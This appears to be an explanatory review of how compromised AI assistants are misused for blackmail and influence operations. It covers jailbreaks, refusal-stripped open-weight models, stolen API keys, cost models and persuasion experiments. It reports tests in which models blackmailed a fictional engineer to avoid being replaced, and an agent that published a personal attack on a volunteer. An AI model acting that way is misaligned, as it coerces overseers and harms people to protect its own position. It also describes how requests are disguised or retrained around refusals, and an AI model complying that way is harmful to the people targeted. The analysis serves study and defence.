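# Misuse of compromised AI assistants for blackmail and mass manipulation: the evidence and the safeguards

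## What a compromised assistant is, and how blackmail differs from manipulation

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer requests in ordinary language and can carry out many computer tasks on their own. Most people use them to write, translate, look things up or program. The same abilities would help someone search stolen files for embarrassing material or run hundreds of fake social media accounts, so developers build their assistants to refuse such work. A compromised assistant is one that serves a harmful purpose because somebody has removed or evaded its safeguards, or because it never had any. People have used such assistants to blackmail chosen victims and to manipulate large audiences, for instance before an election. Blackmail and manipulation work by different means and leave different traces, though public discussion often treats them as one danger.

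### How an assistant comes to refuse

An AI assistant is built on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to predict which words come next. After this training alone, the model may continue a ransom note as readily as a recipe, so developers train it further. People or other AI models rate its answers, and the training rewards the answers they prefer, including refusals of harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's models, describes this further training as the first line of defence against misuse, but one that does not yet stop all of it.

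Other guardrails, which are measures that block or limit harmful output, operate outside the model. The company offering the assistant usually gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message, and these can narrow what it will do. Classifiers, separate programs that score requests or answers and flag or block the harmful ones, are now standard for the most advanced models. The company can also monitor how an account is used over weeks and close it.

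Developers combine these layers because each one lets some attacks through. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be roughly 7 percent. Real attackers learn from their failures, so this figure is only a rough guide, but it explains why a safeguard that stops a casual user can fail against a patient one.

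### How the protections fail to apply

A jailbreak gets a model to do something its safeguards should make it refuse, typically through how the user words the request. It doesn't change the model, and the developer still has a record of the conversation and can close the account.

An assistant can also be compromised by retraining. Someone trains the model further on examples of compliance until it stops refusing, which produces a jailbreak-tuned model that needs no clever wording. This is easiest with an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, run and alter. On a private computer there is no account to close, and no company classifier checks the answers unless the user installs one. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs counted 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed on a single website between January 2024 and March 2026. New ones appeared at about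 89 a month for most of that time and about 338 a month towards the end. Other users had repackaged each model 2.4 times on average, so copies can remain available after the original is deleted.

These figures are rough, because they count postings, several of which may hold the same model, and an AI model did the sorting. 10a Labs also found 1,643 published applications that use or recommend such models. It classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious, for purposes such as hacking and fraud, while the rest could serve good or bad ends. These counts don't measure how many people used any of the models or applications for blackmail or manipulation. Removing a model's refusals makes it comply with harmful requests but doesn't necessarily make it more persuasive. Still, the supply is large, and the *International AI Safety Report* estimates that open-weight models lag less than a year behind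 the leading closed ones. IISD, a policy institute, notes in its summary of the report's 2026 edition that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and to trace.

Someone using stolen or resold access gets past the company's account checks, but the model's refusals still apply. Companies let software use their models through a key, a long password that identifies the paying customer, and criminals steal and trade these keys. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report on misuse the company found on its own service, includes a month-long hacking campaign that ran entirely on stolen keys. The activity appeared under the names of the keys' rightful owners, which is one reason banning accounts has limits.

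The most common route is for a user to request something that looks innocent and hide the purpose, which takes no break-in. A request for a single persuasive message about electricity prices could come from any press office. A journalist preparing for an interview and a blackmailer choosing a victim might both want a summary of what a named person has said and done in public. The harm lies in how the text is used, so the text itself gives a model or classifier little evidence of misuse. In one Kenyan case, Anthropic found an operator ordering political posts in batches of fifty, written to pass for citizens' spontaneous comments. The operator used the same template, word for word, to promote retail brands. Other operators, when refused, asked again in milder terms and continued towards the same end. Much misuse of this sort needs no jailbreak, so counts of jailbroken or retrained models will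 miss it.

### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and blackmail

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt to change what someone believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) divides it by method. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons and leaves the listener free to weigh them. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the listener's capacity to reason by misrepresenting things or exploiting biases. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief. Coercion removes options until the target has little real choice.

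Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most proposals into those that treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Each has awkward cases. Defining manipulation as trickery leaves out guilt trips and nagging, which are visible to their target and need not involve falsehood, yet which most people would call manipulative. Defining it as any influence other than reasons would include dressing well for an interview. A workable compromise, close to one the philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978, is that manipulation bypasses someone's judgement by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness. An influence operation is an organised effort to manipulate, or at least sway, public opinion while hiding who is behind it.

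Blackmail has several legal definitions. In England and Wales, the *Theft Act 1968* defines it as an "unwarranted demand with menaces" made for gain or to cause someone a loss. The demand is unwarranted unless the person making it believes both that there are reasonable grounds for it and that the threat is a proper way to back it up. This definition covers many kinds of threat, but in everyday use blackmail means demanding something under threat of revealing or publishing damaging material, whether true or fabricated. It is usually called data extortion when the material is an organisation's stolen data, and sextortion when it is sexual images, real or fabricated.

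Three short cases show where the borders run.

Personalisation means fitting a message to what is known about its recipient, and by itself it is compatible with honest persuasion. If a bank infers from a man's browsing that he is short of money and shows him a truthful advert for a loan, he can still read the terms and decline. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a person's weaknesses in making decisions, and mentions high-interest loans aimed at the financially desperate as a worrying example. By that definition, the bank's advert is manipulative if it exploits the man's desperation in a way he could not easily notice. A truthful advert can therefore be manipulative, though reasonable people will disagree about which ones are.

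The second case is easier to classify, because it is manipulation under nearly any definition. A woman gets friendly messages from someone who claims to have gone to school with her. After some weeks, the sender tells her a story about a candidate in the coming election. The sender invented both the school connection and the story, and the woman would weigh the story differently if she knew.

In the third case, a stranger writes to a married man that he has proof of an affair and will publish it on Friday unless he is paid. The proof is genuine, and the man is afraid because he understands his position exactly. This is blackmail, which works by coercion. Susser and colleagues point out that coercion, like honest persuasion, is done openly, whereas manipulation depends on concealment. Those who define manipulation as pressure would draw the line elsewhere, and some of them treat blackmail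 as a form of manipulation. The disagreement is partly about words, but the difference in mechanism remains under either definition.

Real cases mix manipulation and blackmail. If the false school friend manipulates the woman into sending intimate photographs and then demands money, the blackmail begins with the demand. A blackmailer may also base the threat on a deception by bluffing about what he holds. If the images are fabricated, the victim knows they are false but may pay anyway because other people might believe them.

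A threat can succeed by changing only what the target expects to happen if they refuse, whereas manipulation fails unless it changes the target's beliefs, feelings or choices. Claims about the two therefore need separate evidence. An experiment in which an AI shifts people's views on taxation doesn't show that an AI would collect more ransoms, and a rise in sextortion doesn't show that voters are being misled.

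### A person who blackmails with AI, and a model that blackmails in a test

A second confusion comes from widely reported experiments in which the AI was the blackmailer. In 2025 Anthropic placed models in a fictional company, where a model read internal emails showing that it was going to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic tested 16 models across several such scenarios. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) gives results for five of them, which resorted to blackmail in 79 to 96 percent of runs of this test. Anthropic had deliberately limited the choices to failure or harm, so the rates show what the models could do under that constraint but are weak evidence of how often they would resort to blackmail in ordinary use.

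The results are also dated. The Jerusalem Post reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer blackmail in these tests. But *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a real incident in which an AI agent tried to make a volunteer reverse his rejection of its contribution to a software project by publishing a personal attack on him.

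Lynch and colleagues distinguish agentic misalignment, where a model pursues its own aim against its instructions, from harmful compliance, where a model carries out a user's harmful request. Misuse by blackmailers is almost entirely harmful compliance. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal who chose to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it, and who had Claude do much of the work. A model that never showed agentic misalignment in Lynch and colleagues' fictional company might still help such a person, especially if he hid the purpose of the work.

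### How researchers measure persuasion

In most experiments on persuasion, researchers ask volunteers to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, randomly assign them to talk with an AI or do something else, and then ask them to rate the statement again. Because the assignment is random, the groups should differ on average only in what happened between the two ratings.

Suppose the average in the AI group moves from 50 to 58, and in the comparison group from 50 to 52. The effect of the conversation is then 8 − 2 = 6 points. A 6-point average effect could mean that everyone moved a little, or that one person in ten moved by 60 points and nobody else moved. It also doesn't measure how many people changed their minds, since someone who goes from 30 to 36 still disagrees.

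A different sample of volunteers would have given a slightly different number, so researchers report a 95 percent confidence interval. If they repeated the experiment many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true effect. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 20 points in individual changes, the interval around the 6-point estimate runs from about 3.5 to 8.5. With only 50 people in each group, it runs from about −2 to 14, and the researchers could not rule out that the conversation had no effect. The interval accounts only for chance variation between samples, not for volunteers who differ from the general public or an effect that fades within a week.

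The choice of comparison matters as much as the size of the groups. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. Their comparison group read information cards that favoured one side, as the AI did. The result therefore measures what conversation adds beyond slanted reading, and the effect might well have been larger against a group that read nothing. The researchers also gave participants the chance to commit money, because people can mark a scale without risking anything. They counted the model's manipulative moves separately from their effect, having found that frequent moves did not consistently go with success. An attempt rate, the share of conversations in which a model tries to persuade as instructed, likewise does not show whether anyone was persuaded.

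### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers, mostly in economics and security, use theory to predict what should happen if AI makes it cheaper to produce a message or search someone's files. Theory can identify what limits an attacker, such as the number of victims who will pay, but its conclusions are only as reliable as its assumptions. Controlled experiments can establish cause and effect, which makes them the best evidence on manipulation. They provide little evidence on blackmail, because no ethics board would let researchers frighten people with real secrets. Even experiments on manipulation have to keep the stakes low, and the participants know they are in a study.

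Threat reports show, often in great detail, how particular people used an assistant, but they are poor evidence of how common misuse is. Anthropic says that the cases it publishes are the most notable ones, not typical ones, and that it can't see what happens in an influence operation once the material is live. Threat reports also seldom show how much uplift AI gave, meaning the extra harm an actor could do with AI beyond what the same actor could do without it, because nobody observed the same criminal working without AI.

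Victim surveys and police figures are the most direct evidence of harm, and they are indispensable for studying blackmail. But they miss people who were too ashamed to come forward, and they rarely establish which tool the offender used. A victim may be unable to tell whether a fabricated picture came from a mainstream assistant, a retrained open-weight model or ordinary editing software.

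## What theory predicts about cost, scale and limits

Most blackmailers want money, so they have to cover their costs. A campaign against individuals pays when:

chance of success × gain from a success > cost per target

An attacker must also count the effort spent on people who never pay. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), the security researcher Cormac Herley used this reasoning to explain why most internet users escape harm despite careless security. An attacker who studies each victim reaches far fewer people than one who sends everybody the same message, so the extra effort is worthwhile only against people who are much more valuable targets than average. Such people are rare, since by Herley's figure fewer than 2 percent of Americans have above-average wealth.

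Attackers have had to choose between many shallow attacks and a few deep ones. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argued that language models could let attackers carry out many deep attacks.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a blackmailer researches people one by one and writes to each. One target in 100 pays, and each payment brings in $1,000, so the expected gain is 0.01 × $1,000 = $10 per target. The time spent on research and writing costs $47 per target, and accounts and payment channels cost another $3. The blackmailer therefore loses an average of $40 per target and, if the same share of targets paid, would need $5,000 from each payment to break even.

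If an AI assistant cuts the cost of research and writing to $1 per target, the total cost per target falls to $4, the profit is $6, and the break-even payment drops to $400. People who could pay between $400 and $5,000 become worth attacking, although nobody is more likely to pay. If the operation costs $3,000 to set up, the attacker needs 500 targets to recover that money.

Safeguards change different terms of the calculation:

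| Safeguard | Term it changes | Profit per target |
|---|---|---|
| None | | $6.00 |
| The assistant's refusals cause $7 of extra work | Cost rises to $11 | −$1.00 |
| The assistant refuses, but an open-weight model does the job for $1 more | Cost rises to $5 | $5.00 |
| A platform stops half the messages | Chance of success falls to 0.5% | $1.00 |
| Banks recover half the payments | Gain falls to $500 | $1.00 |
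| Advice stops three in four payers from paying | Chance of success falls to 0.25% | −$1.50 |
| Each target carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of an arrest that costs the offender $50,000 | Cost rises to $9 | $1.00 |

The campaign stays profitable if only half the messages are stopped or only half the payments are recovered, but doing both turns the profit into a loss of $1.50. A safeguard that looks weak alone may therefore still be worth having. Refusals are less useful the cheaper the blackmailer's next-best option is. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, reached the same result for propagandists, finding that a company's monitoring adds little to their costs once a comparable open-weight model exists.

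*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) models AI decoys that pose as victims and keep scammers talking. In the model, scammers spend more and have a smaller chance of reaching a real person, at least until they learn to tell the decoys from real people.

Cheaper attempts also make it easier to find viable victims. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley considers an attacker who needs one success in 20 when only one person in 10,000 is a viable victim. The attacker must find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among viable victims than among everyone else. In the invented example, the blackmailer working by hand also needs one success in 20. At $4 per target, one in 250 is enough, so the sign need only be about 40 times more common.

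### How well real figures fit

Fred Heiding and colleagues did a similar calculation for phishing, which uses deceptive emails to get people to click a harmful link. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), they allowed half an hour of work per target for a human expert and one minute for a person using their AI tool. Both kinds of email drew clicks at about the same rate. At American wages, and with a mid-range assumption about how many clicks lead to money, their figures imply an expected gain of about $1.70 per target, compared with a cost of about $17 by hand and 63 cents with AI.

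The conclusion depends heavily on the share of clicks that lead to money, which the researchers borrowed from ordinary online marketing. At the lowest rate they tried, even the AI campaign lost money at American wages. Using Russian wages and including $16,120 in development costs, they estimated that the campaign would break even at between 2,859 and 54,123 targets. They left out the work of turning a click into money, so they probably overestimated profits.

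The most expensive part of blackmail may be reading people's messages to find compromising material. Carlini and colleagues had a model search for compromising relationships in a public archive of emails from 150 employees of one company. It found an affair, but they estimated that having the model search the whole archive would cost several thousand dollars, or at least about $20 per employee. They considered some of their attacks too expensive to use widely in 2025 and expected falling prices to change that. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that individuals had sustained hacking campaigns against many victims, and that such campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

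*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) also predicts that automation will make smaller organisations profitable targets for data extortion. Gangs had favoured prominent ones, with average payouts above $2 million.

AI probably changes more than the cost of an attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack by the number of attackers, how often each attacker tries, the chance of success and the damage. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. The inputs were estimates by experts and by AI models imitating experts, and the researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

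### Limits on blackmail that writing does not remove

The formula treats the chance of success as a given. In blackmail, that chance depends on whether the offender has damaging material, whether there is a way to pay, and whether the victim believes the threat and expects payment to keep the offender silent.

An assistant can search stolen messages for damaging material, but someone has to steal them first. Fabricating the material requires no theft, so anyone with a photograph online becomes a possible target, however blameless their life. The victim can truthfully say that the image is fake, and as fakes become familiar, other people should be readier to believe it. They may also be readier to believe someone who falsely disowns a genuine image, an effect called the liar's dividend. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, found only limited evidence for this effect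 and thought that existing trust in the speaker mattered more than the technology. Being believed doesn't fully protect the victim, because a sexual image can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows it is fake.

The victim's doubts about the threat and about the promise of silence can go into one formula. Someone who weighed the matter coldly would pay at most:

(chance of publication if they refuse − chance if they pay) × harm from publication

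Suppose, again with invented numbers, that publication would do $10,000 of harm, and that the victim sees a 50 percent chance of publication after refusing to pay and a 40 percent chance after paying. Paying is then worth at most $1,000. If the victim thinks the blackmailer is bluffing, or will publish regardless, paying is worth nothing.

Good writing can make a bluff more convincing. *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (2019) describes mass sextortion emails sent with surprisingly little effort. The senders varied the price by the language of the email but reused payment addresses across campaigns, so they apparently weren't tracking which threats worked. An assistant could add personal details that make such a sender seem to know more than he does. It can't prove that he has deleted every copy or that he won't demand more later. An anonymous sender also lacks the record of keeping promises that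 a named gang can build. However, frightened people don't always calculate, and some will pay more than the formula predicts.

Collecting payment is a more practical limit. Banks can reverse many transfers, so criminals recruit people to pass the money on, and Herley notes that each recruit is usable only once or twice. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) likewise finds that in fraud on online platforms, each extra account for taking money out needs its own investment and doesn't get cheaper with scale. Cryptocurrency avoids the reversals, but the victim has to be able to obtain it. An offender who sends ten times as many threats will therefore not make ten times as much money without the means to collect it.

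### Why cheap text is not the same as mass influence

For manipulation of a large audience, the corresponding formula is:

total effect = people reached × average shift per person × how long the shift lasts

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an operation reaches 100,000 people and moves them by an average of 2 points on a 100-point scale for 10 days. Multiplying these gives 2 million point-days. If the operator writes ten times as many posts but the same people see the same number of them, the total doesn't change. If a platform removes the accounts early and only 20,000 people see the posts, the total falls to 400,000. Compared with the original 2 million, a correction that halves the duration lowers the total to 1 million, and messages that shift people by 3 points raise it to 3 million. Point-days don't measure votes, and a small total concentrated in a close contest could matter more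 than a large one elsewhere.

AI makes the text much cheaper to produce. Musser estimated from reported wages and workloads at Russian propaganda outfits that a post written by a person cost about 44 cents, with a range from 6 cents to $1.91. Generating one with a model cost about a cent, though a person would usually have to check it. He estimated that a model begins to save money when about a quarter of its drafts are usable, and that a very reliable one could cut the cost of content by up to 70 percent. These estimates cover only the writing, and operators still need accounts that don't get taken down and channels that people read.

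Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* that a propagandist needs a capable model, access to it, a means of distribution, and a receptive audience. They expected cheaper writing to attract more propagandists, and varied wording to make their networks harder to spot than those that copy and paste. They also foresaw chatbots that would argue with people one at a time, which could affect how far each person's views shift as well as the cost of each post.

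### The case that AI swarms are a serious danger

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) develops this into an argument about groups of AI agents. The paper defines a malicious swarm as a group of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in different voices, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Its argument depends on several premises, some better supported than others.

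One argument for expecting AI to make influence operations more effective is that human labour held earlier ones back. Russia's Internet Research Agency reached a narrow audience on Twitter in 2016, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. On this view, that was partly because human operators were expensive and slow, so automation should help. But people may simply be hard to persuade, in which case faster operators would fail too.

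The next premise is that agents can enter communities and stay there undetected. Platforms often find coordinated accounts because they behave too much alike, so agents with different habits would be harder to detect this way. Staying undetected would increase their reach and, because they can run continuously, might make the effect last longer. Researchers have shown the components working separately, but this does not establish whether thousands of such accounts could survive on a real platform. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect a continuing contest between detection and evasion.

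A swarm would also improve by experiment, trying many messages and spreading those that do best. Clicks and likes are easy to count, but they measure popularity rather than persuasion. If individual changes of opinion vary by about 20 points, detecting a one-point difference between two messages takes roughly 6,000 people per message, and the swarm would have to find out what each of them thinks. Swarms may therefore learn to attract attention much faster than to change minds.

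The most important premise concerns how much each person's opinion shifts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that people respond more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence, so a crowd of apparently independent voices could change opinions where a single advert would not. This is a plausible reason why a swarm might be more effective than a large number of articles. The effect depends on readers believing that the accounts belong to real members of their community, and the researchers acknowledge that growing scepticism and a return to trusted news outlets could weaken it. They present the harms as conditional, and as more likely where platforms profit from engagement regardless of its source.

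Two of the dangers they describe don't require a large audience. A swarm that harasses a journalist only has to reach that journalist. False articles meant to enter the training data of future AI models have to reach the programs that collect that data, and may have hardly any human readers.

In a follow-up paper, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect operations that combine people and AI to come first, with people supplying local knowledge and credibility. They also studied Africa, where only 36 percent of people used the internet in 2025. This limits direct exposure, but those who are online include many journalists, politicians and teachers, who can spread a false story to everyone else.

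### The case that distribution is the bottleneck

Simon, Altay and Mercier think that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown. False stories were already cheap and plentiful before generative AI, yet most people consumed very little of them. A small, very active group, typically people with strong partisan views or little trust in institutions, consumed most of them and had no trouble finding them. Adding to the supply doesn't increase demand or give people more time to read. Reaching people costs more than writing for them, and AI does little to lower that cost.

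On quality, they argue that people read so much more reliable news than misinformation that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to shift the balance towards misinformation. On personalisation, they cite studies that found small effects from targeted political messages. Simon and Altay later made the same judgement about elections in *Generative AI and elections*, calling the concerns "overblown in light of the available evidence".

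This is a strong reply to the fear of a flood of text, but it is weaker against swarms, which would supply fake people as well as false content. In a 2023 footnote, Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the possibility of chatbots that befriend people at scale and then mislead them, calling it entirely speculative. Long conversations with AI have since become ordinary. The researchers also acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies with strong news media.

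### What would count as evidence

If distribution is the bottleneck, real users should spend about the same share of their attention on covert propaganda as before, even as AI-written posts multiply, and most fake accounts should talk mainly to one another. The opposing view, held by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, would gain support from AI-run accounts that won large real followings, especially if opinion then moved in the communities those accounts entered but not in similar ones they left alone. Failure to find any swarms would be weak evidence against their theory, because it predicts that swarms will be hard to detect. Recording what volunteers see online would be a better test, because researchers could recheck the records as detection improved.

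The cost argument predicts that blackmailers will target more people of modest means and demand less on average. If credibility and payment are what limit blackmail, the number of threats should rise much more than the number of people who pay.

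## Experiments on how far AI conversation changes political views

Researchers have run experiments with tens of thousands of paid participants to measure how far an AI conversation moves people's political views and how long the change lasts. In the largest experiment, a conversation of about ten minutes moved views on a policy by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale. Preferences between well-known candidates moved much less, and most of the change faded within months. When a chatbot had to work its arguments into everyday use, it had almost no effect.

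### The effect of one conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated some statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, explained their view in writing, and then discussed the issue with one of 19 AI models, which had been instructed to persuade them of a particular position. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. Across all the versions the researchers tried, a conversation moved people an average of 9.4 points further than the control group. For a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the average was 11.8 points.

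Much of this effect occurs without a conversation. Some participants only read a 200-word message by an AI model, which moved them by about 7 points, so conversation added 3 to 3.6 points. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, likewise found that single messages from openly available models changed views, even on polarised subjects such as an assault weapons ban. A propagandist can get people to see a post far more easily than to hold a nine-minute discussion. But these participants had agreed to read the messages, unlike most people scrolling past a post.

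*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on persuasion during three real election campaigns. Before the 2024 American presidential election, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The team ran similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their national elections in 2025. Participants knew the model would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

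These three experiments had no neutral group, so the results compare people whom the models pushed towards opposite candidates. On a scale from 0 for one candidate to 100 for the other, the two groups ended up 2.9 points apart in the United States, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. If both models were equally persuasive, each moved its group by about half that gap. The effect was larger among people who initially favoured the other candidate. In conversations about policy, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump, according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more traditional political ads*.

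David Rand, one of the researchers, told 404 Media that Americans had already heard a great deal about both candidates, whereas Canadian campaigns start shortly before the vote (404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections*). An experiment in Massachusetts on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs fits this explanation, since many voters had probably heard few arguments about the measure. Among the 193 participants without extreme views, those who talked with a model arguing for the measure ended up 23 points more favourable than those whose model argued against it. Obscure contests may therefore be easier to influence than presidential ones.

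### Comparison with adverts and human persuaders

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models with ordinary campaign adverts in two experiments with 19,145 participants. They measured the share of people who supported a policy afterwards, so their figures can't be compared directly with changes in average ratings. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower college fees, the chatbots raised support by 20 percentage points and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video the researchers had tested in an earlier study. The videos lasted a minute at most, while the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words over seven exchanges. The comparison therefore applies to people who finish the video or the conversation,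 and a video may still reach more of them for the same money.

Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Without any jailbreak, the models argued the assigned side in every conversation in the first experiment and in all but one in the second, where Claude declined.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models were more persuasive than humans, including experts, in text conversations about British policies. Compared with a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political, ordinary people moved their partners by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The AI's lead over these groups ranged from 4.6 to 8.2 points. The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours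 and stood to win up to £1,000. Coaching the debaters on how the AI had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Older reviews were less favourable to AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) concluded that models can match human persuaders, but that results depend strongly on the model, the form of the conversation and the subject. A separate meta-analysis by Huang and Wang pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports that it found no difference between AI and humans in changing attitudes or behaviour, but that AI was worse at changing what people intended to do. These averages would be consistent with the newer results if many of the pooled experiments used weaker models or single messages, where writing quickly gives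 AI little advantage.

### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues designed their experiments to separate the possible sources of persuasive power. Their estimates are all in points on the 100-point scale:

| Lever | What changed | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Ten times as much computing in the initial training | 1.6 |
| Training for persuasion, open-weight models | A second model picked the reply most likely to persuade | 2.3 |
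| Training for persuasion, leading commercial models | The same method | 0.6 |
| Imitation of successful conversations | Further training on about 9,000 persuasive dialogues | 0.3, which could be chance |
| Instructions | Asking for facts and evidence, compared with simply asking the model to persuade | 2.3 |
| Density of claims | Each additional claim that someone could check | 0.3 |
| Personalisation | Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 |

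Model size matters less than the table suggests. The 1.6-point figure combines all the models, but among those that AI companies had trained in their own ways, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from making a model 100 times larger.

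Training for persuasion is most directly relevant to compromised assistants. The researchers built a model to predict how much each possible reply would change the participant's mind, and used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidates at every turn. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Many models as small as the open-weight one can run on a laptop. However, the method needed data from more than 56,000 earlier conversations, which few propagandists have.

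Telling the model to supply facts worked better than seven other instructions, some of which came from well-known theories of persuasion. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's views at length before arguing, worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive. The study's conditions with more checkable claims per conversation also tended to have larger effects. Similarly, when Lin and colleagues told the model to avoid facts and evidence, the gap between the two groups fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada, and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland.

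Speed may explain the AI's lead over coached human debaters. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' experiments, the AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and pace, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12 and its lead disappeared. The restriction also changed the length and rhythm of the conversation, so the result doesn't prove that the drop in claims removed the lead.

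Chen and colleagues tested the same instruction to supply facts and found no overall benefit. For GPT-5, it cut the effect from 20 points to 11. The gains they report for Claude and Grok are small relative to their margins of error. In their ratings of 4,790 of the conversations, persuasion was strongly linked to urging people to act, but not to using sources and numbers. GPT-5 urged action unusually often when left to choose its own approach, so the instruction may have replaced a more effective one. The ratings can't establish cause, since a model may urge action mainly on people who are already coming round, but they do suggest that the best way to persuade varies from model to model.

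Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues picked out the conversations that all these features together predicted would be most persuasive. Their average effect was 15.9 points, and 26.5 points among people who had initially disagreed.

### Why persuasive settings were less accurate

The same conversations contained more errors. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. The model rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate. But about 30 percent of claims in the most persuasive conversations were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 percent per conversation across the study. Asking the March 2025 version of GPT-4o for facts and evidence lowered its share of accurate claims from 78 percent to 62 percent. An operator who asks only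 for facts can therefore spread falsehoods unintentionally.

The errors seem to have been a by-product of making many claims. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, and an explicit instruction to fabricate information didn't increase persuasion either. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy isn't inevitable, since among open-weight models the team trained in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

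Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that participants' sense that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match), so their own judgement offered little protection. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the two 2025 studies, point out that the models in Lin and colleagues' experiments made more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates, in every country and despite instructions to be factual.

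### The dispute over personalisation

Many people fear that AI will be most persuasive when it knows whom it is talking to. The best-known evidence for this is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the experiment, 900 people each debated either another participant or GPT-4 for about ten minutes on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

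With this information, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81 percent compared with a human opponent who lacked it. If half of the people who debated a human ended above some level of agreement, about 64 percent of those who debated the informed GPT-4 would end above it. Without the information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Giving human opponents the same information did not make them detectably more persuasive.

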